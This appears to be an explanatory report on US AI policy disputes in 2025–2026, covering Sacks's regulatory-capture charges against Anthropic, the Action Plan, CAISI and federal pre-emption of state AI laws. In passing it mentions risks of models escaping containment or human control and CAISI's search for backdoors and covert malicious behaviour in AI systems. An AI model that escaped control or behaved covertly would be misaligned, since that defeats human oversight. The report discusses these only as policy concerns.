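People who wanted strong AI rules were angrier about Anthropic's draft than Sacks was. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

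The draft also made it difficult for the government to win in court. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

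Anthropic's draft would have pre-empted SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, replacing them with federal law, but would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights alone. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this probably made it harder to get a dangerous model blocked than under existing law.

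Hashim praised the draft's provisions on company security and said it handled the dangers of models escaping containment and AI automating AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a post. He said Congress should override state safety laws only in return for "a very strong federal standard", and promised to rewrite the clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended the use of courts by comparing it with emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that in workplace cases the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thought a dangerous model should likewise be taken down before the argument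 begins.

In December, Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task by writing a complete document with overly broad pre-emption language. That makes a personal scheme by Amodei less likely, but congressional offices had received the draft as Anthropic's position.

Sacks thought the bill would cover too many companies, while the advocates thought it would do too little to restrain the biggest ones. Both could be right, and a bill with both flaws would fit Stigler's theory, because it would burden small competitors with paperwork and leave the strongest companies with little to fear from the government. This combination is the best evidence for the charge of regulatory capture, although OpenAI and Google would have gained as much as Anthropic from the weak enforcement.

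Making dangerous models so hard to block fits badly with the rest of what Sacks alleged, that Anthropic wanted to frighten the government into cracking down on its rivals. Hashim's explanation is more plausible: the Trump administration had punished Anthropic, and the company wanted protection from being punished again.

### Amodei's November plan

About a month later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed much tougher rules, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a risky training run, whereas the October draft had covered only a model's release or use. He opposed a general pause but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

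Sacks called this regulatory capture too, as Axios reported in December. On November 30 he again criticized a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the cost would burden smaller developers and could give richer ones an edge. A company at that threshold spends about 1% as much on a training run as the leaders do, if they all pay the same price for computing. A legislator who wanted to regulate only the leaders could easily meet his objection by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test.

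The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. Suppose one company reaches a certain level three months before its rival, and each then has to wait 75 days. The leader keeps its three-month lead, but it loses 75 days in which its better model could have sped up its research, while a rival too weak for the rule to apply loses nothing. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic could lose a lot of research speed this way.

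Suspicion is still reasonable when competitors agree to slow down together. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Companies that jointly limit what they produce act like a cartel, and cartels usually fail because some members cheat. A law that forced everyone to comply would prevent that cheating.

Sacks responded in September that worried companies should slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks preferred product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does, to a system of government approval. In an interview that month, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe, according to CBS News' *It's up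 to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

Liability costs careful companies little, needs no compute threshold and creates no license that could shield incumbents from competition. But a start-up worth $20 million cannot pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less than it should, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A company that slows down alone also loses customers to those that don't, and a private agreement to slow down together might break antitrust law.

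Sacks would not have had to choose between the two approaches. Cimino said the October draft left state liability law in place.

### Who lobbied for what

Large AI companies don't all want safety rules, though they should if the rules mainly protected them from small companies. A Massachusetts senate proposal would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with the other large companies over the proposal. Google can afford an audit more easily than almost any other company, so if it expected audits to shut out competitors, it would have good reason to support them.

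The split doesn't completely clear Anthropic. The company markets itself as the careful developer, and compulsory audits might cost it less than Google or OpenAI while drawing attention to its strengths. But seeking an advantage over other large companies would be different from trying to crush start-ups.

Companies that wanted lighter rules together spent far more on lobbying than Anthropic did. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta's total covers many subjects besides AI, such as privacy and children's safety, so it overstates the difference in AI lobbying.

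Anthropic was also heavily outspent on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers that included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favored one light national standard in place of state laws. Meta put tens of millions more into its own committees for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

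Anthropic's $20 million gift makes it a major political donor, and it is fair to ask what the company expects in return. The same question applies to Leading the Future, which began with five times as much. Either side may be right about the policy, since spending shows only how much a donor cares about the result.

### The same charge against Sacks

Sacks's own financial disclosure listed stakes in hundreds of technology, AI and crypto companies, some held directly and some through his firm, Craft Ventures, according to the Revolving Door Project. He and the firm sold about $200 million in crypto-related holdings when he joined the government, but he kept many other investments.

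It is a crime for a federal official to work on a matter that affects his own finances. The official who appointed him can waive the ban by certifying in advance that the interest is too small to be likely to affect his work. The White House gave Sacks such waivers for crypto and AI. The waivers made his work lawful, but the White House was judging whether its own adviser had a conflict.

In November 2025 the *New York Times* published a long profile of Sacks, describing decisions he had made that could benefit his investments and his friends. emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025), a scornful blog post, collects the reactions. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said Sacks typified an administration in which "the tech bros are out of control". Sacks published a reply of about 1,500 words and attached a letter from defamation lawyers. Andreessen and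 Benioff, among others, praised him.

Sacks's spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest, saying that government service had cost him money and that he "wants the entire American tech stack to win". This is a serious defense, because someone who knows AI well enough to advise a president has probably worked or invested in it, and a policy that helps thousands of companies is not a favor to one. But an investor with stakes across an industry profits when the whole industry does well, so wanting all of it to win is also in his financial interest.

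Sacks's defense is harder to apply to a dispute over chips. The GAIN AI proposal in Congress would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Packer said in the Fresh Air interview that Sacks and Trump told Republicans in Congress they did not want it, and it failed. Nvidia, which sells the chips, didn't want it either, but it would have helped American start-ups that were short of chips. Sacks has argued that selling chips abroad keeps other countries dependent on American technology, so he may have opposed the proposal out of conviction.

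Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now sits on the science council that Sacks co-chairs, as do Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin of Google. Packer counted about one academic scientist among the council's 15 members and called the arrangement a kind of institutional corruption, though perhaps a legal one.

Stigler's theory also covers this side of the dispute, because an industry can use its influence to get subsidies or prevent rules. The Revolving Door Project points to the tax incentives, loan guarantees and federal land that the administration has offered for data centers. Sacks, like Anthropic, may have believed what he said about the good of the country. But Anthropic had to persuade lawmakers to adopt its proposals, while Sacks spent 2025 helping to write the government's policy.

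## How far did the language shape federal policy in 2025?

Almost none of what Sacks wrote on X about doomers reached the federal documents he worked on. The main 2025 texts on AI research and testing contain neither "doomer" nor "fear-mongering", although a leaked draft order on state laws used similar language. In the main texts, officials complained about burdensome rules and ideological bias, but they also kept more work on dangerous AI than one would expect from their speeches.

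### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It was one of 78 items on the list, between an order about COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and another about sanctions in the West Bank. Trump justified the list by attacking diversity programs, open borders and climate policy, and gave no reason that concerned AI.

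Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described Biden's AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), criticized "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and used the word "dangerous" to describe Biden's order, not AI. Neither text includes a position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

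Someone outside the government did use the label when reacting to the decision. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the end of an order that "the AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place", The Washington Times (2025) reported. "Decels" are people who want to slow AI down.

In his January 23 order, Trump told his science adviser, his national security adviser and Sacks to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

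*Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the actions' immediate impact "limited". The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to regularize frontier developers' reporting duties, but never issued a final version. A proposed rule that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models was also never finalized. Trump's general freeze on new regulations stopped both. The government had no finished system for collecting regular, compulsory reports on the most powerful models, but it lost its best prospect of getting them.

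Agencies had already completed much of the other work Biden assigned, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. When the budget office revised its memos, it dropped some of Biden's safeguards but kept minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" uses of AI, according to the consultancy Software Improvement Group.

Trump also took longer to revoke Biden's order to speed up the building of data centers on federal land than the one that put duties on AI developers. Biden signed the data center order in January 2025, and Trump left it in place for six months, until he issued his own order on the subject on July 23, according to the legal database CounselStack.

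### NIST's research partners

In early 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) changed the wording of its research agreement for outside scientists who work with the AI Safety Institute. Smith (2025), citing a report in *Wired*, writes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partners, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST had listed "responsible AI" among the kinds of expertise it wanted when it first invited organizations to take part in 2023.

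The new wording clearly comes from Trump's January 23 order, which named "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" as the goals of AI policy and ideological bias as the thing to avoid. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that his directive on bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners by April. The order never mentions doomers, but it was enough for NIST staff to cut the word "safety" even if they had never heard of them.

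Smith, who studies AI bias at Berkeley, objected mainly to the loss of fairness research. Her team had found that ChatGPT's answers were more demeaning and condescending when people wrote in varieties of English such as African American or Indian English. The agreement also dropped a word that mattered to people who feared extinction, but it is unclear how much of their research stopped. The change altered the terms of a voluntary partnership without adding or removing any duties for companies.

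In 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of the consortium, which had started with more than 280 organizations, and cited the January order and the Action Plan. In its FAQ, NIST told members that "much of the Consortium's previous work will continue".

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CFR's *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* pointed out that Trump's January order left the AI Safety Institute's future open. The institute had survived the repeal because it rested on older Commerce Department powers. ARI predicted that month that the institute would at least get a new name with a focus on innovation and American leadership. In February there was talk of gutting it. Fortune (2025) thought this would seem inconsistent with the views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation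 hearing.

On June 3, Lutnick announced that he was renaming the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

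This is a poor description of an institute that relied on companies' cooperation and had no power to censor or regulate them. NIST (2024) had said the institute's purpose was to "advance the science of AI safety" and deal with the risks of advanced systems.

Lutnick also gave CAISI largely the same duties as its predecessor. It would stay inside NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards and test whether models endangered national security. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

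The word "demonstrable" is probably the closest any of these documents comes to the dispute over doomers, since it echoes Andreessen's demand for testable predictions. A laboratory can show that a model helps a novice with a virus, but not that some future model will escape human control. Lutnick's wording favors work on the first kind of risk, though it doesn't forbid work on the second. He asked CAISI to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI systems of America's adversaries.

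CAISI also had a new kind of duty, which was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Defending an industry's products overseas may make it harder for CAISI to report that one of them is unsafe.

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a shift from reducing long-term risk toward speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for ARI, saw it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was closer on the substance, since CAISI kept testing models and signed new testing agreements with companies in 2026. But Carvao had a point about priorities, because the published evaluations listed in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) are all of Chinese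 models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3).

### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on July 23, signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. It opens with a race for "global dominance" and then turns to "red tape". The plan calls for agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, review the Federal Trade Commission's past cases against AI companies and steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws.

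America's AI Action Plan explains the repeal of Biden's order by quoting Vance's remark in Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". "That is why", it says, Trump acted on his first day. But Vance spoke in Paris three weeks after the repeal. He had made the same argument as a senator, so it could have influenced the decision, though Trump did not give it as a reason in either January order.

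The plan's main text uses the word "safety" only in "safety-critical", but it includes a good deal of what most people in the field would call AI safety.

#### Research on how models work

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the signatories wrote, "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." They added that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behavior hard to predict.

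America's AI Action Plan proposed a research program led by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. The program would cover interpretability (working out how a model's internal calculations produce its output), control (keeping a system within limits even when it misbehaves), and robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make it fail). The plan also called for a "hackathon" in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses, and it stated that all three subjects would get priority in the next national research plan.

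Clark made much the same point about poorly understood systems that October, and Sacks, who had signed the plan, responded by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering. Clark saw the lack of understanding as a reason to be afraid. The plan describes it as an obstacle to using AI in defense and other work "where lives are at stake". It presents the research as a way to get more out of the technology, though Clark's fear could motivate the same experiments.

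#### Tests of frontier models

America's AI Action Plan warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It asked CAISI to test frontier models for these dangers together with the companies that make them, and told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for this work. It reasoned that because American models are ahead, the dangers found in them are a preview of what adversaries will soon have, an argument that fits the race with China.

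*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists this passage first. Bullock, a LawAI researcher, was a demanding critic who later faulted Anthropic's draft bill for inviting lenient audits.

#### Biosecurity

The toughest proposal concerned biology. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone with bad intentions could order pieces of a dangerous virus. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders by comparing them with known pathogens and checking who the customer is. It would enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Suppliers would also share information about suspicious customers, so that a person refused by one company could not simply try another.

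This mandate is fairly strict, even though the administration had spent six months denouncing burdensome requirements. It applies to laboratories and DNA suppliers, and the plan puts no comparable duty on AI developers. A company could decline CAISI's tests and release its next model without telling the government anything about it.

### The plan and the dismissal of doomers

Sacks published his post against the "Doomer narratives" 17 days after the plan appeared. The post did not strictly contradict the plan, because he was arguing mainly against the idea of a rapid take-off, and the plan is mostly about misuse by people and unreliable machines. His statement on the plan, which a research blog at Virginia Commonwealth University reprinted, was about winning the race and avoiding "Orwellian uses of AI".

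The plan fits less well with what he had written about jobs. In June he had called warnings of job losses an influence operation. The plan he put his name to in July says in its introduction that AI will complement workers, not replace them, but a few pages later it proposes federal money to retrain people after "AI-related job displacement". It also calls for the Labor Department to study how many people are displaced.

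Dean Ball's views may be part of the explanation. Ball, an adviser in Kratsios's office, was the plan's main staff drafter, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Action Plan*. He had opposed SB 1047, California's stricter safety bill. But in an October 2024 article for *Time*, he and Kokotajlo asked AI companies to disclose more about their most advanced systems. Someone with those views might well write a plan that requires little of companies but focuses heavily on what their models can do.

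Groups that worried about AI risk were fairly pleased with the plan. ARI described the interpretability and control research as "at the heart" of the plan and considered many of the plan's provisions part of a bipartisan consensus. In November, the Center for a New American Security was less enthusiastic, calling the plan an "ambitious foundation" but also a "high-level blueprint" with gaps (CNAS 2025).

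McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) described the plan's goals as nonbinding. On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed three orders that did bind agencies. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) lists their subjects as politically neutral chatbots for the government, faster permits for data centers and exports of American AI. None was about catastrophic risk. The order on chatbots includes the phrase "an existential threat to reliable AI", but it refers to diversity, equity and inclusion, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

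Agencies' later actions are a better guide to their priorities than the plan's text. The Wilson Center checked all 103 recommendations against public records up to August 27, 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly done and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. CAISI's evaluations were among the clearer successes. The plan's toughest safety proposal, on biosecurity, had the least to show in public. The Wilson Center found neither the new enforcement nor the system for sharing information about customers, although some of the government's work may be secret. Federally funded laboratories were still working under a 2024 framework in which suppliers attest to their own screening.

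### What caused the turn?

The timing is evidence against the idea that the officials' public language drove policy. Trump repealed Biden's order before Vance spoke in Paris and months before Sacks's posts about doomers. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, five months before Trump chose Sacks for the White House. Earlier language may have had an influence, since Andreessen had published the argument in a 2023 essay and investors who agreed with him were raising money for Trump by the summer of 2024. The essay could plausibly have influenced the platform through them, but nobody has shown that it did.

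The content of the policy is also evidence against contempt for doomers as the main motive, because officials mostly cut things that doomers cared less about. The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk, but it kept work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI control. The cuts mostly hurt AI ethics researchers, many of whom think the fear of extinction is a distraction.

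The reporting rule is the strongest evidence on the other side. It was the part of Biden's policy aimed most directly at catastrophic risk, it would have affected only a handful of rich companies, and the administration did not replace it in 2025. Hostility to doomers would explain that, but so would a legal objection raised by some Republicans in Congress, who thought Biden had misused the Defense Production Act to collect the information.

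Officials may have had other reasons for these policies and used the language only to justify them. A wish to undo Biden's record explains the repeal very well, since the list included 77 other items and most had nothing to do with technology. Rivalry with China is a theme throughout the Action Plan and explains why CAISI tests Chinese models. It does not explain why the administration let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China that same summer, unless officials accepted Sacks's theory that such sales keep other countries dependent on America.

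The effect of industry lobbying is harder to assess. The White House received more than 10,000 comments before it wrote the plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. But the invitation to comment already contained the phrase "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from the January fact sheet, so the White House had settled on deregulation before the companies replied.

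Lobbying may better explain what survived. ARI counted more than 45 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, that had supported a law to make the AI Safety Institute permanent. Voluntary testing is a small burden for such companies and gives them an answer to people who want compulsory testing. In its March comment to the White House, ARI (2025) also urged the government to use the institute against biological and cyber threats, which is roughly the job Lutnick and the Action Plan gave to CAISI.

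The language and the policy could also both have come from the same appointments. Trump's January order assigned the plan to Sacks and Kratsios, who then made many of the speeches. Two men who already disliked AI regulation would be likely to argue against it in public and write against it in private, without one causing the other. Some evidence suggests that individuals mattered this much. In June 2026, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Sacks, after leaving his White House post, had secured a shorter and voluntary testing period in a new order.

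The wish to reverse Biden's record and the appointments of Sacks and Kratsios together explain most of what happened in 2025. The appointments alone do not, because Trump had promised the repeal before he made them, and Lutnick, who renamed the institute, came from finance and was not part of Sacks's circle. The language about doomers probably mattered less, affecting what officials called things and how much they were willing to demand of AI companies.

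Internal records, especially dated drafts of the Action Plan, could show whether this is right. If an early draft required developers to report on their models, and someone deleted the requirement with a note about doomers, the language would matter more than the public documents suggest. If no draft contained such a requirement, the choice of who wrote the plan would look decisive. NIST's emails about the research agreement would show whether staff removed "AI safety" because of the January order, as the wording implies, or because someone had told them the term was now associated with the wrong side. It would also help to find an official with no ties to Sacks or Andreessen who dropped a program and cited doomers as the reason.

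NIST and Kratsios's office have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, though they can often withhold drafts. Records from Trump's closest advisers won't become open to such requests until five years after he leaves office, which would be 2034.

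## How was the language used against state AI laws?

Congress has written few laws specifically for AI, so most such laws in the US come from the states. From the spring of 2025, the White House and its allies in Congress tried several times to override them, mainly citing cost, competition with China and "woke" AI. In October Sacks added the charge of fear-mongering, which appeared in a draft executive order but not in the version Trump signed.

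### The case for one national rule

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. A valid federal statute defeats any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. It can set a limit that state rules may not exceed, or a minimum standard that states may strengthen, as with the federal minimum wage. A president cannot pre-empt state law just by signing an order, because the power has to come from Congress or the Constitution.

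The case for pre-emption starts from the fact that a company that puts a model online serves all 50 states at once. Suppose five states each require an annual bias audit of hiring software, but define "bias" and "audit" differently. The company can pay for five audits, build five versions or obey the strictest state everywhere. If it obeys the strictest, that state's legislators are making rules for people who never voted for them. Compliance also has fixed costs, which weigh most on the smallest companies. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the patchwork of state rules a "complete barrier to entry" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of supporting statements from June 2025. That July, Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws and nearly 1,000 more proposals.

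Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the historical argument when he opened a hearing on May 8, 2025. According to the committee's record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he praised Congress for regulating the early internet lightly and for passing a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, so that state laws would not "balkanize" online commerce. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50% larger. He thought the country that led in AI would shape the century, and that the United States could lose to China if it regulated as Europe does.

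The precedent is weaker than Cruz made it sound. The 1998 moratorium was originally set for three years, though Congress kept extending it. It blocked certain taxes but did not block rules about fraud or safety. Cruz also gave shale oil and gas part of the credit for American growth. The argument about cost is sounder, but it supports having the same rules everywhere, which a strict national law would achieve as well as a lax one. The first federal proposal contained no national rules.

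### The ten-year moratorium

The R Street Institute proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to TechYes. In May 2025, House Republicans put one into Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill, and the House passed it. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but everything in it has to concern money. On June 5, Senate Republicans therefore published a version that tied the moratorium to funding. A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new money for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

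Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation in late June that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". He said Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems turned AI into "the left's DEI police". He also attacked a California bill that Newsom had vetoed, apparently SB 1047. Although that bill was about catastrophic risk, he called it "left wing" and did not complain about doomers.

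Cruz had come closer to the argument about fear at the May hearing, where he said Biden's order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and inspired similar efforts in the states. As the committee's senior minority member, he had also warned against letting fear of new technology produce a "new regulatory superstructure", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. He told the hearing that many people in the industry had "foolishly" supported such rules, but he did not accuse companies of spreading fear for profit. Sacks, by contrast, would later call Anthropic's support a strategy.

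Cruz's allies wrote mostly about cost. Of the 11 supporting statements his committee collected, five used the word "patchwork" and one named China. None mentioned doomers, fear or political bias.

#### Amodei's article

Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times* on the day Senate Republicans published their version. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling the motives behind it "understandable", including the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws and to compete with China. But he considered a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology he thought could fundamentally change the world within two years. He mainly objected that the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

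Amodei wanted Congress to make developers publish how they test their models and what they do about the risks. He thought that until then states should pass only narrow transparency laws, "not overly prescriptive or burdensome", which a federal standard could later replace. He objected only to pre-emption without a federal standard. Most of the state bills did not follow the article's advice to stick to transparency, which weakens Sacks's later claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a state regulatory frenzy.

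His argument depends on his forecast. If AI develops slowly, Congress has time to write a national law during a moratorium, and the states lose less by waiting. But the moratorium had no provision for ending early if AI developed faster than its supporters expected.

#### The Republicans who resisted

The opponents included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she couldn't "imagine destroying federalism". Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators liked the AI laws their own states had passed and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. The Markup (2025) also found Republicans who were worried about jobs and deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people.

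Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the resistance to the moratorium because she wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which guards musicians against AI copies of their voices. Cruz answered that the act was safe, because the moratorium spared "any law of general applicability". A ban on impersonating a singer would count as general if it covered any means of doing so, not only AI. But lawyers could disagree about whether a law written partly with AI in mind qualified. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, accepted that overregulation and Chinese competition were real risks, but thought the definitions were still too broad.

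Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that this version would still weaken protections against discrimination in housing, credit and employment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Blackburn then withdrew from the agreement, saying the text could let Big Tech go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

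On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once the compromise had failed. Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the defeat. Sacks and Kratsios had backed the moratorium, and it was the top priority of big technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Those companies wanted less regulation, although Vance had warned in Paris that incumbents seek regulation to protect themselves.

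### The second attempt and the leaked draft

Cruz tried again in September with a legislative framework that included a plan to prevent "often-conflicting" state rules. He too warned of disaster if the United States lost the race with China, which he called "existential to the future of the American economy" in prepared remarks released by the Senate Commerce Committee.

In October, Sacks combined the older complaints about cost and bias with the newer one about fear-mongering. He said on his podcast that a "regulatory frenzy" in the states was encouraging "woke AI" and would produce a patchwork that hurt start-ups. MeriTalk reported that he singled out California and Colorado. In his post about Anthropic that month, which Pietsch reported, he blamed the same frenzy on the company's fear-mongering. Unlike the other complaints, this one was about where the state laws came from rather than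 what they did, so even if true, it would not show that they were bad laws.

By November 19, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress decided not to include a ban in the annual defense bill, according to Briefly's *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*.

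A draft executive order that leaked in the same weeks blamed state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy." The phrase is so close to the wording of Sacks's October post that it probably came from him or someone who had read the post. The draft would also have given Sacks what Briefly called "immense influence" over AI policy.

### The December order

Trump signed the final order on December 11, 2025, without the draft's passage about a fear-based strategy. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave three objections to state regulation: 50 different regimes are hard to comply with, "particularly for start-ups"; some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models; and some regulate beyond their own borders. He also wrote that the country was in a race with "adversaries".

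The phrase's removal is weak evidence that officials had changed their minds. A judge can strike down a state law because it burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with a federal statute, but not because its supporters' fears were excessive, so lawyers preparing for court had good reason to cut the phrase. It also would have been unlikely to win over Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida, who worried about losing the power to protect his citizens.

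The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include transparency laws such as California's SB 53.

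States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. Sacks and Kratsios would draft a bill for Congress. All six sections that assigned this work gave Sacks a role.

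Sacks had defended the plan three days earlier in an X post called "One Rulebook for AI". MRC Free Speech America (2025) quoted him as saying that an AI model developed in one state, trained in another and run in a third is "clearly interstate commerce", and that the Constitution's framers meant the federal government to regulate such commerce. This is a good argument that Congress may write a national AI law, but it doesn't show that states must stay out until Congress does. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote in response to Trump's order that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No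 President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Sacks also denied that the plan was an "AI amnesty" and promised to leave child safety laws alone (*David Sacks says AI preemption won't apply to state laws*). The order fulfilled this promise only in part, because its child safety exemption covers the bill that Sacks and Kratsios were to draft, but not the lawsuits or the limits on funding.

### Courts and Congress in 2026

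The White House published proposals on March 20, 2026, that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the proposals "light on protection". The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for listing onerous state laws, and the law firm Jenner & Block (2026) noted in its May newsletter that the list had still not appeared.

#### Colorado

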